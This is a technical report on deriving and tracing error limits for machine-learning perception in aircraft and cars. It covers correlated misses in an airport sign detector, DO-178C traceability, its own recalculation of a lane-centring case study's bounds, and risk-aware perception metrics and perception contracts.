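The binomial formula assumes that misses are independent from one image to the next. But the twelve images show the same sign within 1.2 seconds, and the sign's size in the image grows by less than a third in that time. If low sun or dirt hides the sign in the first image, it is probably still hidden in the twelfth.

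Test results for another aircraft network show errors clustering in this way. *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (Paul, Prince and colleagues, 2026), a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, discusses a network that estimates an aircraft's position and heading on a runway. Even when trained on images from all conditions, the network had a mean squared error of 15.7 at night, compared with 2.7 to 3.7 in the morning, in the afternoon and under overcast skies. During a night landing the network receives only night images, so the large errors occur close together.

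If the model always gave the same answer for all twelve images of a sign, the vote would not reduce the miss rate. With a 10% miss rate per image, the component would still miss 10% of signs, 500 times the target.

The beta-binomial model covers the cases in between. The miss rate now varies from one encounter with a sign to another, following a beta distribution, while its average stays at *p*. Within an encounter, misses are independent at that encounter's rate. The probability of *m* misses becomes:

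P(m) = C(12, m) × B(m + α, 12 − m + β) / B(α, β)

B is the beta function, α = p(1 − ρ)/ρ and β = (1 − p)(1 − ρ)/ρ, where ρ is the correlation between two images of the same sign. With p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.1, α is 0.9 and β is 8.1. The probabilities of seven to twelve misses add up to 0.0081, about 40 times the target.

The figures for the correlated cases below were calculated for this report and are not in Pai's paper. They all assume an average miss rate of 10%.

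| Correlation | After one miss, chance of missing another image of the sign | Probability that the component fails | Multiple of the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 0.00005 | 0.25 |
| 0.011 | 11% | 0.0002 | 1 |
| 0.05 | 14.5% | 0.0022 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 19% | 0.0081 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 55% | 0.073 | 363 |
| 1 | 100% | 0.1 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.011 is enough to eliminate the margin, and images taken a tenth of a second apart are probably more strongly correlated than that. Pai gives no measured correlation, but if it were 0.1, for illustration, the network could miss no more than about 0.9% of images, so it would need a recall of 99.1% instead of 90%.

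A few very difficult signs are enough to cause the problem. Suppose one sign in 1,000 is so faded that the network never detects it. The component then misses at least one sign in 1,000, five times the target. Yet these signs add only 0.1 percentage points to the average miss rate, far too little to notice in a test with a tolerance of 1.2 points.

### Pai's reply

Pai acknowledges that the images are correlated, which violates the binomial model's independence condition, but justifies the model on the grounds that it is used only to set the requirements. Testers may not use it to show that a component meets them. They must verify the component against all ten requirements with realistic, correlated data. The ten include the original limit on missed signs, so a component that actually meets them all also meets the target, however its errors cluster.

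Suppose that, like the stop-sign detector that passed MLR1, the network always misses the same 10% of signs and finds the rest in every image. Its recall is 90%, so if the limit of 0.187 applies to an average, the network meets all its requirements. The voting code also works as required. But the component still misses 10% of signs, and only the component-level requirement, in its two forms, reveals this.

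The reply therefore justifies the full set of requirements, but only if somebody tests the component directly on whole encounters with signs. It does not justify deriving a 10% miss rate from 2 × 10⁻⁴. Pai also argues that the requirements meet the objective "by construction", but for the network's requirements this is true only if errors are independent. This matters when one company supplies the network and another builds the aircraft system, because a supplier's guarantee of 90% recall would not show that the system meets its target.

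The derivation still gives developers an upper limit on the miss rate. At miss rates this low, variation between encounters can only raise the probability of failure above the binomial figure for the same average. A network that misses more than 12.4% of images therefore cannot meet the target under the six-detection rule, unless a miss on one image makes misses on others in the same encounter less likely. Developers can reject such a network before testing the whole component.

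Testing the component-level limit directly takes many encounters. To show with 95% confidence that the component misses fewer than one sign in 5,000, testers need about 15,000 independent encounters without a failure. For 99.9% confidence, they need about 34,500. Testing the network would hardly take less effort if its 26,393 samples have to be independent, since each image might then have to come from a different encounter.

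Counting images overstates the number of independent samples. At twelve images per sign, 26,393 images represent only about 2,200 encounters. The runway data that Paul and colleagues describe contain 26,396 test images, by coincidence three more than Pai requires, but they amount to far fewer independent samples because all of them come from a simulated aircraft moving along one simulated runway, with one image taken per second.

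### False alarms and degraded images

None of the ten requirements limits false alarms. If a single detection were enough to confirm a sign, a network could miss the sign in 49% of images and still meet the target, but every false detection would trigger a warning to the crew. Pai avoids the problem by assuming that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign and by considering only situations where a real sign is present.

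In use, false alarms have many more opportunities to occur than misses. An aircraft meets two No Entry signs per flight on average, but a ten-minute taxi contains 500 periods of 1.2 seconds, and the component could raise a false alarm in any of them. Both kinds of error share the same budget in the fault tree. Pai allocates all of it to misses and therefore calls the present requirements too optimistic. Reserving half the budget for false alarms would lower the limit on the miss rate only from 12.4% to 11.1%, still above the required 10%. Setting a limit on false alarms would be harder because they can persist, like the advertising board mistaken for a stop sign. Pai suggests extending the calculation with a multinomial model, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

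Robustness is also missing, although AMLAS requires it. Pai assumes that the camera works normally, that data reach the network uncorrupted, and that the code preparing the images does not distort them. As a next step, Pai proposes dividing the permitted 12.4% error rate between failures caused by abnormal inputs and failures on new but ordinary images, but gives no method for choosing the shares. Correlation would also make this difficult, because snow on the lens affects all twelve images, and a small share of snowy encounters could therefore exceed the component's budget while hardly changing the average.

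### Limits without a derivation

Engineers can also set error limits directly, based on how severe a failure would be. Dalla Corte (2026) does this for models that output a number, such as a change of course, in *Safety Process for AI-based Application*, a master's thesis written with the helicopter maker Leonardo. As with a car's lane-centring system, there are no hits and misses to count, so Dalla Corte counts how often the error exceeds a safe threshold. The limit is 10% of the time for failures with minor effects and 5% for those with major effects, and both limits are lowered to allow for the model performing worse in use than in testing.

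Dalla Corte calls these values ambitious but achievable, and does not derive them from a failure probability. The 10% matches Pai's figure only by coincidence. It would apply both to a system that acts on every output, for which Pai's target would allow 0.02%, and to one that combines twelve outputs, for which it would allow 12.4%. The thesis presents the limits as one of several safety measures, along with monitoring and fallback functions, so they do not have to guarantee safety alone.

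The thesis also limits the error rate in the conditions where the model performs worst, to 15% for minor effects. Unlike a limit on the average error rate alone, this restricts how much errors can cluster in those conditions. It would still be too loose for the sign detector, because at a 15% miss rate the component would fail more than three times as often as its target allows, even if the errors were independent.

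Paul and colleagues list no numerical error rate for their network, although they assume that a failure of the runway system could be catastrophic. They require the network to calculate the aircraft's angle to the runway and its training data to include all known variations. The system has three cameras, each with its own perception unit, and the flight computer has to announce a failure if all three disagree for ten cycles in a row. This check assumes that errors are independent across parallel cameras rather than across consecutive images. If the three units run the same network and darkness misleads them all in the same way, they will agree on a wrong answer and the computer will not announce a failure.

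### Starting from the trained model

Pai works down from the acceptable failure rate to the network. *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021) works from the bottom up, estimating a trained classifier's reliability as the probability that it misclassifies an input drawn at random from actual use.

Such an estimate needs an operational profile, which describes how often each kind of input occurs in use. Dong and colleagues combine the profile with evidence of robustness, meaning how often the classifier errs on small variations of an input. An error rate on common inputs then counts for more than the same rate on rare ones. They also work top-down, using HAZOP and fault trees to divide the system's safety target among its parts. This gives the target that the model's estimated performance has to meet.

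An operational profile could also repair part of Pai's calculation. Engineers would apply the binomial formula separately to each operating condition and then weight the results by how often each condition occurs. With invented figures for the sign detector:

| Condition | Share of encounters | Miss rate per image | Probability that the component fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear | 70% | 4% | 0.0000001 |
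| Low sun | 20% | 15% | 0.0007 |
| Snow | 10% | 42% | 0.196 |
| Weighted average | | 10% | 0.020 |

The average miss rate is exactly the permitted 10%, but the component fails in about 2% of encounters, roughly 100 times the target. Almost all of these failures happen in snow. The engineers could require a lower miss rate in snow or tell crews not to rely on the system there, but a single limit of 10% implies neither remedy.

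Calculating each condition separately does not remove the correlation within it, since one snow-covered sign may be legible and the next completely hidden. The result also depends on a profile that engineers have to estimate. If snow accounted for 20% of encounters and clear weather for 60%, the same network would miss 13.8% of images and the component would fail twice as often.

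## Can each model requirement be traced back to a hazard?

Pai's limit of 10% missed signs per image depends on a fault tree, a taxiing speed and a voting rule. If the aircraft's top taxiing speed rises, the camera has less time to take images before the pilot must react, and the limit no longer follows from the target. So that somebody notices, traceability links should lead from the changed speed to every requirement that depends on it, and from any requirement back to the hazard behind it.

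### Why the links break

In conventional software, a comment can link code to a requirement. Aravantinos and Diehl (2018), in *Traceability of Deep Neural Networks*, give the example of a function with the tag "REQ_123" written above it. A function without a tag may be unnecessary or do something nobody asked for. If a requirement's tag appears nowhere in the code, the programmers have probably forgotten to implement the requirement.

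The aviation software standard DO-178C requires links at every level, so that reviewers can trace a line of code up to a low-level requirement, a high-level requirement and finally the needs of the aircraft. High-level requirements describe what the software must do, while low-level requirements are detailed enough for a programmer to write the code from them "without further information".

A neural network's code only describes layers of multiplications and additions, and could be the same for a network that detects pedestrians and one that detects road signs. The two networks would differ in their weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no particular weight implements a requirement such as "recognise people pushing bicycles". *Toward Certification of Machine-Learning Systems for Low Criticality Airborne Applications* (2022) concludes that the traceability objectives of DO-178C are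 "not achievable for an ML model". This does not matter at assurance level D, because the objectives for low-level requirements do not apply there.

They do apply at level C. *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023) proposes treating the trained networks as the low-level requirements. Testing the networks against the high-level requirements then counts as checking that the two levels agree. This may satisfy the wording of the standard, but checking the networks against low-level requirements that are identical to them cannot reveal any errors.

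DO-178C also asks developers to identify "derived" requirements, which come from design decisions rather than from a higher requirement, so that safety assessors can examine them. A programmer who makes the software ignore signs less than ten pixels wide can report that rule as a derived requirement, but a network may have learned the same rule without anyone knowing. *Runway Sign Classifier* acknowledges that identifying such requirements directly is practically infeasible.

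Retraining also makes it harder to know which requirements to test again. When a programmer changes a function, its tags identify them. But if developers add a thousand snowy images and retrain a network, every weight can change, and the network may become worse at recognising bicycles even though the bicycle images are the same. Shahbeigi and Hawkins describe this as a disconnection between the requirements and the evolving behaviour of the model. No link can show which tests the retraining has affected, so the safe response is to repeat them all.

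### Links to data and to earlier versions

Aravantinos and Diehl look for a substitute for low-level requirements, because if engineers could divide "recognise pedestrians" into steps detailed enough to program, they would not need a network. They replace these requirements with all the information a training program needs to produce the network: the training data, the architecture (the arrangement of the layers) and the learning configuration, which includes the formula that scores errors during training, the software versions and the random seed.

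Each image then needs a link to a high-level requirement. If the requirement is to recognise obstacles in an urban context, every image is urban, so they all get the same link, which does not justify including any particular one. Aravantinos and Diehl therefore add a "domain coverage model", which divides the environment into parts such as one-way streets and roundabouts. They consider a part too broad to be useful if it contains too many images and too narrow for the dataset to cover if it contains too few, but they do not define either threshold.

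Engineers find a good architecture mostly by trial and error, so often the only reason for choosing it is that it worked better than the last one. Aravantinos and Diehl suggest documenting this by linking each version to its predecessor and to the predecessor's score on a single metric, so that reviewers can check that every change brought an improvement. The metric can reflect danger, for example by tolerating a car mistaken for a pedestrian but not the reverse.

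A gain in a single metric can still hide worse performance for one group. Suppose a test set contains 900 people on foot and 100 in wheelchairs, and the metric is recall. The old version of the network finds 810 of the first group and 80 of the second, or 89% overall. The new version finds 855 and 50, or 90.5%. The record would show a justified improvement, although the network now misses half of the wheelchair users instead of a fifth.

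Aravantinos and Diehl admit that developers could cheat by deleting the intermediate versions and presenting the last attempt as the first. They also exclude the hazard analysis and the links from software requirements to system requirements, so requirements can't be traced all the way back to a hazard. The paper's appendix includes the anonymous reviews from SAFECOMP, a computer safety conference that rejected it in 2019. One reviewer praised the links between versions and scores but objected that the links to the data give no confidence that the trained network meets its requirements. The objection is fair, because the proposal documents how a network was developed, which helps in investigating a failure, but only tests can show how the network behaves.

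### From marks in a matrix to reasons

Husen and colleagues (2022) do work from the top down. According to Shahbeigi and Hawkins, they describe a system with six modelling techniques, including goal models, STPA and safety cases, and use a matrix to show which elements of the different models are related. Shahbeigi and Hawkins object that the paper does not explain why these elements are related.

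In the stop-sign detector's matrix, for example, a mark would show that MLR1, the limit on mean average precision, comes from SR1, the detection requirement. The mark would be correct, but it would not show that a detector can meet MLR1 and still miss twice as many signs as SR1 allows.

Tracing requirements was a problem before machine learning. *Advanced Traceability*, a chapter of a textbook by Dick, Hull and Jackson, describes a defence contractor who prepared for an audit by laying the requirements along one side of the office floor and the code along the other, then taping pieces of string between them. The chapter recommends that each group of links include a satisfaction argument, an explanation of why the lower-level requirements are enough to meet the higher-level one.

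Its main example is a military vehicle that must cross soft, wet mud. The requirements derived from this include power to all wheels, a ground clearance of at least 25 cm and a weight of at most 1.5 tonnes. With links alone, a reader cannot tell where the 1.5 tonnes come from. The fuller version explains that the vehicle has three axles and that the mud supports 0.5 tonnes per axle. If the designers later remove an axle, a reader can see that the weight limit must fall to one tonne.

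The argument also states whether the lower-level requirements are all necessary or are alternatives. For example, a cooker that has to boil ten litres of water in four minutes can have an electric plate or a gas ring, and the gas ring also needs sufficient gas pressure. Links alone from the boiling requirement to these three items would not show that a cooker with an electric plate needs no gas.

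The chapter calls the strength of the mud domain knowledge, meaning a fact or assumption about the world that the designers cannot change. Such assumptions can become false while the software stays the same. The chapter attributes a series of accidents on the New York underground in the 1970s to an assumption about the stopping distance of trains. The assumption was true when engineers designed the signalling, but trains became heavier over the years and needed more distance to stop.

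Shahbeigi and Hawkins consider satisfaction arguments promising for ML and suggest that these arguments connect performance metrics with data requirements and operating scenarios. Retraining a network does not affect the reasoning that "a recall of 95% is enough because the car has 150 chances to see the sign", but the evidence that recall is 95% is then out of date. Separating the reasoning from the evidence would let engineers see what to renew, but the survey gives no worked example.

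### Lane centring, level by level

In *A Case Study on Defining Traceable Machine Learning Safety Requirements*, Shahbeigi, Hawkins and colleagues (2025) present what they describe as the first detailed case study of its kind. The function they study keeps a car in the middle of its lane on a US highway. A network finds the lane markings in camera images. A tracker uses them to estimate how far the car is from the lane's centre, and extrapolates from earlier images when the markings briefly disappear. A controller then steers the car. The car is 1.8 m wide, the lanes are 3.7 m wide, and the speed is a constant 31 m/s (112 km/h).

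The hazard is that the car leaves its lane unintentionally or collides with something. The requirements below it are as follows, slightly shortened:

| Level | Requirement |
|---|---|
| System | The car stays within the safe drivable area, with a failure probability below 10⁻⁸ per hour |
| Perception | An error of more than 0.66 m in the car's lateral position lasts no longer than 143 frames in a row; the permitted failure probability is 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour |
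| Perception | The tracker does not extrapolate for longer than 0.94 seconds |
| ML component | Limits on position error, on false markings and on missed markings; fewer than 94 consecutive frames without a detection |
| ML model | Accuracy at least 0.889; recall above 0.910; precision above 0.995; mean squared position error below 0.66 m |

A table in the paper links each model requirement to the component requirements it supports and shows where each link is justified. A developer can use these links to trace every model requirement in the case back to a hazard. For example, the requirement that precision exceed 0.995 traces back to the limits on false markings and position error, then to the 0.66 m and the danger of leaving the lane.

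Engineers also need to check the links from the top down, to make sure no hazard lacks a requirement. A hazard analysis of a generic lane-centring system for NHTSA, the US road safety agency, identified five safety goals for the vehicle, 47 functional safety requirements and 26 additional ones. The case study follows a single system requirement, so it shows how to build a chain of links but does not attempt a complete set.

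### One requirement in three templates

At component level, Shahbeigi and colleagues argue that the usual sentence patterns for requirements are not enough. Their example uses EARS (Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax), which gives engineers a few fixed patterns with a condition and a response. NASA's FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) has fields for the scope, condition, component, timing and response, and translates the sentence into logic that software can check. The case study's template extends FRET's. In the table below, the EARS sentence paraphrases the paper's example, and the other two are illustrations that apply the perception-level limits to the lane detector.

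| Template | Requirement |
|---|---|
| EARS | When the camera can see lane markings, the lane detector shall output their positions to the tracker. |
| FRET | On a motorway, when lane markings are visible and the lateral error exceeds 0.66 m, the lane detector shall within 143 frames satisfy: lateral error at most 0.66 m. |
| Case study | On a motorway, when lane markings are visible, the lateral error shall be at most 0.66 m, except in runs of up to 143 frames, with a failure probability below 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ per hour and a confidence of 90%. |

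A detector that places every marking two metres too far to the left fulfils the EARS sentence, because it still outputs positions. An engineer could add a limit of 0.66 m to the sentence, but the pattern does not require one. FRET can express both the 0.66 m and the 143 frames, but a single run of 144 bad frames violates its requirement, and no one can guarantee that a detector will never produce such a run. The new template mainly adds a permitted probability of failure.

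The template has no field for the component's name, which both other templates include, so readers have to infer from the metric which component is responsible. Its "confidence" field is also unclear. Shahbeigi and colleagues define it both as when the condition must hold, for example "always" or at least 90% of the time, and as the uncertainty about the requirement. If the requirement has to hold only 90% of the time, the detector may break it for six minutes in every hour, which makes a failure probability of a few billionths meaningless. If 90% is instead how certain testers must be that the failure probability is below the limit, it is compatible with a limit that small. Shahbeigi and colleagues leave the details of this field to a later paper.

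### Checking the numbers

How the numbers are derived matters because nobody can test the upper levels directly. Showing with 95% confidence that failures occur less often than 4.7 × 10⁻⁹ times per hour would take about 640 million failure-free hours of driving. The safety argument therefore depends on the model-level figures and the reasoning that leads to them. The paper gives only part of that reasoning. The recalculations in the rest of this section are this report's own.

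The limits of 94 frames and 0.94 seconds suggest that the camera takes 100 frames per second, so 143 frames last 1.43 seconds, during which the car travels 44 m. A car in the middle of the lane has 0.95 m of space on each side. If a position error makes it steer 0.66 m to one side, it still has 0.29 m left on that side. But the requirement doesn't limit the size of the error during the 143 frames. If the controller may steer at the paper's maximum acceleration of 3 m/s², the car can reach the edge of the lane in 0.8 seconds, or 80 frames. It stays in the lane for the full 1.43 seconds only if its sideways acceleration remains below about 0.93 m/s².

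A satisfaction argument for this step would have to include such a limit on the controller, just as the argument for the military vehicle includes the number of axles. The paper's table has columns for justifying the links further down, but none for this one.

**The bound of 0.798.** Shahbeigi and colleagues allow at most 79.8% of frames to contain no detection. The figure follows if 94 frames in a row fail independently of each other and the probability of such a run may be 6 × 10⁻¹⁰:

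p⁹⁴ = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p = 0.798

Besides assuming independence, this calculation mixes up two units. The system requirement limits failures per hour, whereas the formula gives the probability that one particular series of 94 frames fails. An hour contains 360,000 frames, and a new run of misses can begin after any frame with a detection. At the permitted miss rate of 79.8%, about 0.00004 such runs would occur per hour. If each counts as a failure, that is more than 4,000 times the failure rate allowed for the whole car. Keeping them below 6 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour would require a limit of about 70.5%. The correction is small because a slightly lower rate makes a large difference when raised to the 94th power.

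**The bound of 0.027.** For wrong detections, the paper takes some account of the fact that errors persist. It describes a "conservative exponential growth model", in which a temporal amplification factor of 1.05 applies over 143 frames, and arrives at an initial error rate below 0.027. Multiplying 143 probabilities, each 5% larger than the one before, reproduces this figure:

p × 1.05p × 1.05²p × … × 1.05¹⁴²p = 6 × 10⁻¹⁰, so p = 0.027

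Some factors in this product exceed 100%, so they cannot be probabilities. They rise from 2.7% at the first frame to 29% at the 50th, 105% at the 76th and about 2,750% at the last. Capping them at 100% raises the permitted error rate sharply, to about 24%, so the mistake happens to make the published bound stricter than the model requires.

The model's description of persistent errors is a more serious weakness. In the model, one wrong frame raises the chance that the next is also wrong only from 2.7% to 2.8%. But the car moves only 31 cm between frames, so the true chance is probably far higher, as with the twelve images of one airport sign, and the model is hardly conservative.

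The error-rate bound of 0.027 corresponds to an accuracy of 0.973, but the model requirement is only 0.889. This allows an error rate of 0.111, about four times the bound. Putting 0.111 into the product above gives about 4 × 10⁷⁸, which cannot be a probability, so the published formula cannot support the published requirement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues justify the lower accuracy by balancing the bound against "architectural mitigations and offline validation results", without giving figures for either. To make up the difference, the mitigations would have to remove about three in four errors. The tracker may well achieve this for isolated errors, since it can bridge a gap of a few frames. It helps much less in a long run of errors, because it is allowed to extrapolate for only 0.94 seconds and the dangerous runs last longer than 1.43 seconds.

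An accuracy of 0.889 permits about 40,000 wrong frames per hour, and 144 consecutive wrong frames are enough to violate the perception requirement if each puts the position off by more than 0.66 m. If such errors came in runs averaging one second, about 95 runs an hour would be long enough to violate the requirement.

Shahbeigi and colleagues obtain their recall and precision limits of 0.910 and 0.995 by "exploring valid FN, FP, and TN combinations" under the two bounds. The bounds alone would permit a recall as low as 0.882 and a precision as low as 0.866, so they must have used another condition that they do not state.

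The stricter limits still do not guarantee the bound of 0.027. For every 100 frames that contain a marking, a model that just meets them misses nine and produces about 0.46 false detections:

0.09 + 0.91 × (1/0.995 − 1) = 0.0946

The total error rate is 9.46% multiplied by the share of frames with a marking. It stays below 2.7% only if markings appear in fewer than about 28.5% of frames, but on a highway they should appear in most frames. The other bound, on frames without a detection, requires markings in at least 22% of frames. The two limits therefore guarantee both bounds only if the share of test frames with markings is between 22% and about 28.5%, and this condition is missing from the requirements.

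The same calculation shows that a developer could delete the accuracy requirement without changing which models pass. Any model that meets the recall and precision limits has an accuracy of at least 0.905, whatever the share of frames with markings, so it also exceeds the required 0.889. The traceability table gives the requirement its own row and justification, and does not indicate that it is redundant.

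The last model requirement limits the mean squared error of correct detections to less than 0.66 m, to match the limit on lateral error, but a squared distance has to be in square metres. If the limit is 0.66 m², the typical error (the square root) may be as large as 0.81 m, which exceeds the lateral limit. The matching limit would be 0.66², or 0.44 m².

Even with the correct unit, average error would be the wrong thing to limit. A detector that is exact in 98% of frames and off by 4 m in the rest has a mean squared error of 0.32 m², which meets the requirement. If the bad frames occur together, they can place the car in the wrong lane for several seconds. The perception requirement limits how long a large error may last, but that limit is missing from the model requirement derived from it.

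### What a link can establish

These faults are easy to find because the paper shows its chain of requirements. A reader who doubts the 0.889 can go to the paragraph that justifies it and see that the effect of the mitigations is missing. An ordinary list of requirements would give the number without the justification. The case study shows where engineers need a justification, but it does not establish that a model with these scores would keep the car in its lane, and a safety case should not cite it as evidence that it would.

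Shahbeigi and colleagues do not expect their accuracy figures to cover systematic failures, such as a type of road surface on which the network always fails. Developers have to eliminate these, and if any failure during validation is reproducible, the earlier assumptions are invalid and the team has to go back through the safety process. The figures also apply to only one set of conditions, and they want engineers to specify requirements for further subsets of the ODD ("partial operational domains"). They left the full derivations, the comparison with FRET and the general method for follow-up work. A paper with these missing steps was not easy to find in October 2026.

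Another line of research replaces the upper part of the chain with a proof. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) uses "perception contracts", which earlier researchers introduced because learned perception modules have no specification. A contract defines the set of outputs the perception module may produce in each vehicle state. If the car is 20 cm to the left of the lane's centre, for example, the contract might accept any estimate between 10 and 35 cm. Engineers can then prove that the car stays within its lane as long as every estimate is in the permitted set. To cover the step from the car to the 143 frames, such a proof would have to include the controller's steering, which the lane-centring case leaves out.

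The proof does not cover whether the network satisfies the contract. The network's outputs depend on light, weather and road surface in ways that nobody can write down, so researchers check the contract against recorded inputs and outputs. If some recorded outputs fall outside the permitted set, such as an estimate of 50 cm, the engineers have to restrict the conditions in which the contract applies, or widen the permitted set and try again to prove that the car stays in its lane.

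## Which model errors endanger the system?

The lane-centring case produced limits on accuracy, recall and precision, which all weight every wrong frame equally. But the danger on the road depends on where the missed object is, how long the detector keeps missing it and what the car does in the meantime.

A car travelling at 15 m/s (54 km/h) that reacts in 0.5 seconds and then brakes at 6 m/s² needs about 26 m to stop, 7.5 m before it starts to brake and 18.75 m while braking. If the detector first misses a pedestrian in the car's path at 60 m, the car can travel about another 34 m before it has to react. That takes 2.25 seconds, or 67 frames at 30 frames a second. The car therefore still stops just short of the pedestrian if the detector misses them in 67 consecutive frames and reports them in the 68th.

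Suppose testers replay a 120-frame recording of the whole approach at constant speed, and three detectors each miss the pedestrian in 40 frames, so each has a recall of 67%. Suppose also that the car reacts once it is within 30 m of a pedestrian the detector is currently reporting, and then brakes until it stops.

| Frames missed | Recall | Distance at which the car reacts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
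| Every third frame | 67% | About 30 m | Stops more than 3 m short |
| 40 in a row, from 60 m to 40 m | 67% | 30 m | Stops almost 4 m short |
| 40 in a row, from 30 m to 10 m | 67% | 10 m | Hits the pedestrian at 50 km/h |

The run of misses in the last row is much shorter than 67 frames, but it begins just when the car should react. These misses would do no harm if the software kept the pedestrian's last position, as Uber's did after the Tempe crash, or if the car had started braking at 60 m. Therefore, nobody can tell from the detector alone which misses are dangerous. Pai's voting rule for airport signs ignores the order of detections, which makes sense for twelve images in 1.2 seconds, but over a four-second approach the order can determine whether the car stops.

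### Leaving out what the car cannot hit

The simplest remedy is to calculate recall only for objects that the car could hit. If the car takes four seconds to arrive, a person running at 3 m/s can cover 12 m in that time, so someone more than 12 m from the car's lane cannot get in front of it. Suppose a test set contains 200 pedestrians, 40 of them within 12 m of the lane, and two detectors miss 20 each. Both have an overall recall of 90%, but if the first misses only people outside that zone and the second only people inside it, their recall within the zone is 100% and 50% respectively.

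*Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles* (Antonante, Veer and colleagues, 2023) describes an earlier method by Topan and colleagues that calculates such zones with Hamilton-Jacobi reachability. For each road user, engineers work out in advance whether any combination of movements by that road user and the car could lead to a collision within a fixed time. The method assumes that both try to collide, which Antonante's group considers too cautious. A narrower zone needs assumptions about how people behave. If Uber had counted only pedestrians whose predicted path crossed the car's, the woman in Tempe would have been outside the zone until 1.2 seconds before impact.

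Engineers can also run the car's planner twice, once with the true objects and once with the detected ones, and measure how much the two plans differ. The metric planning KL-divergence (PKL) does this with a learned planner. If the detector misses a car in a side street and the plan stays the same, the miss doesn't affect its score. But the metric also counts harmless changes of plan, such as moving 20 cm to the left in an empty lane.

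### Better detection, worse braking

In *The Decision Value of Perception Compute*, Cong and Luong (2026) tested whether better perception leads to better decisions. They ran the same detector on each image at a low and a high resolution and passed the two resulting lists of detected objects to a simple braking controller. The controller considers only objects in a 2.4 m wide corridor ahead of the car and chooses whether to keep speed, slow down or brake hard. A penalty score compares its choice with the one called for by the objects actually present.

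In 3,376 frames from nuScenes, a public collection of driving recordings, the higher resolution changed the penalty in only 273, or 8%. Across four datasets and several controllers and planners, 34% to 62% of such changes made the penalty worse. In 25% to 51% of the nuScenes frames where both the penalty and a measure of detection quality changed, one improved while the other worsened.

In one frame, the detector found a bus only at high resolution. The bus was outside the corridor, but the software estimated its position from the image and placed it inside, so the controller braked hard unnecessarily. Under a requirement for higher recall, detecting the bus would count as an improvement. The error was in the estimated position, which is a reason to limit position error alongside any limit on misses, as SMIRK's developers did.

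Cong and Luong score one decision at a time in a fixed scene, so their figures do not measure how many crashes better detection would cause or prevent. The penalty also covers changes of command, which affect comfort more than safety. They used general-purpose detectors without adapting them to driving, and a manufacturer's own detector might do more good at high resolution.

### How much riskier is the true scene?

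Antonante and colleagues compare risks directly. Their method assumes that a separate monitor has noticed a perception failure, for example because the radar reports an obstacle that the camera does not. The software then constructs an alternative scene that contains the obstacle, predicts many possible futures for both scenes, and gives each future a cost that is higher the closer the car comes to a collision. The relative risk is:

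R = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

A is the cost in the scene the car perceives, B is the cost in the alternative scene, and θ is a threshold. The researchers set θ so that a share *p* of the costs in the perceived scene lies below it. θ is therefore high when a car ahead is already cutting in, so a small error about a distant cyclist does not raise an alarm. The software samples the two scenes separately, so it cannot calculate R exactly. Instead, it calculates a lower bound from 1,000 samples of each scene and raises an alarm if that bound exceeds 0.9.

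The car collided with something in 24 of 100 simulated scenarios designed to include errors such as ghost obstacles, missed vehicles and misread traffic lights. The F1 score in the table combines precision and recall. The counts were calculated from the published rates, and the comparison in the last row is not in the paper.

| Method | Collisions with an alarm (of 24) | False alarms (of 76) | F1 score |
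|---|---|---|---|
| Relative risk, *p* = 0.99 | 22 | 5 | 0.86 |
| Relative risk, *p* = 0.95 | 23 | 11 | 0.79 |
| Probability of collision | 22 | 57 | 0.43 |
| Worst-case reachability | 23 | 71 | 0.39 |
| An alarm every time | 24 | 76 | 0.39 |

The paper reports double the score of the best rival, but the rivals hardly score better than an alarm that never stops. The drop in false alarms is more impressive, because a car that stopped for 71 harmless errors out of 76 would be useless. With *p* = 0.99, the median alarm came 3.03 seconds before the collision. That would be early enough for the car in the opening example, which has to react 1.75 seconds before it would reach the pedestrian.

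The guarantee behind the alarms does not cover the best row, where *p* = 0.99. To allow for sampling error, the formula adds √(ln(2/0.1) / 2,000), or 0.039, to *p*, so the software would need a cost below which 102.9% of the samples lie. No such cost exists, so the lower limit on R is zero and, by the published formula, the alarm would never sound. The program presumably handles this case in some other way. For the guarantee to hold at this setting, the software would need about 15,000 samples per scene, and it already takes 0.29 seconds on average for 1,000. The problem does not arise at *p* = 0.95.

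Antonante and colleagues also made each alternative scene by adding a little noise to the true one, so they tested the risk estimate but not the monitor that has to detect the failure. If camera and radar both miss a pedestrian, the monitor finds no contradiction and there is no alternative scene to compare. Engineers could avoid depending on the monitor by making the comparison before release, on recordings where they know the true scene, and limiting the number of high-risk errors per hour instead of the number of all errors.

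### Perception contracts

Such a limit still relies on the test recordings including the dangerous cases. The perception contracts introduced with the lane-centring case aim at proof instead. The set of outputs that a contract permits in each vehicle state has to meet two conditions, which *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* states as follows (with one symbol corrected):

- Conformance: for every state x in R and every environment e in E′, h(x, e) ∈ M(x).
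- Correctness: for every state x in R, f(x, g(M(x))) ⊆ R.

R is a set of safe states, and E′ is the range of light and weather that the contract covers. The perception module h produces an estimate, the controller g turns it into a command, and f gives the vehicle's next state. M(x) is the set of permitted estimates. Conformance means that h's estimates always lie in M(x). Correctness means that the vehicle stays in R for any estimate in M(x).

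For a simple lane-keeping example, let R be all positions within 0.9 m of the lane's centre. Positive offsets are to the right of the centre. At each step, the controller corrects half of the estimated offset. If the true offset is *d* and the estimate is *y*, the next offset is *d* − 0.5*y*, which stays within 0.9 m if *y* lies between 2(*d* − 0.9) and 2(*d* + 0.9). The last column shows a second controller, which corrects the full estimated offset at each step.

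| True offset | Permitted estimates, half correction | Permitted estimates, full correction |
|---|---|---|
| 0 m | −1.8 to 1.8 m | −0.9 to 0.9 m |
| 0.5 m | −0.8 to 2.8 m | −0.4 to 1.4 m |
| 0.9 m | 0 to 3.6 m | 0 to 1.8 m |

With half correction, an estimate that is 1 m too far left does no harm in the middle of the lane, but at the right-hand edge it makes the controller steer out of the lane. An estimate that is 1 m too far right is harmless at that edge because the car turns back more sharply. All three errors are the same size, so a limit on mean squared error does not distinguish between them.

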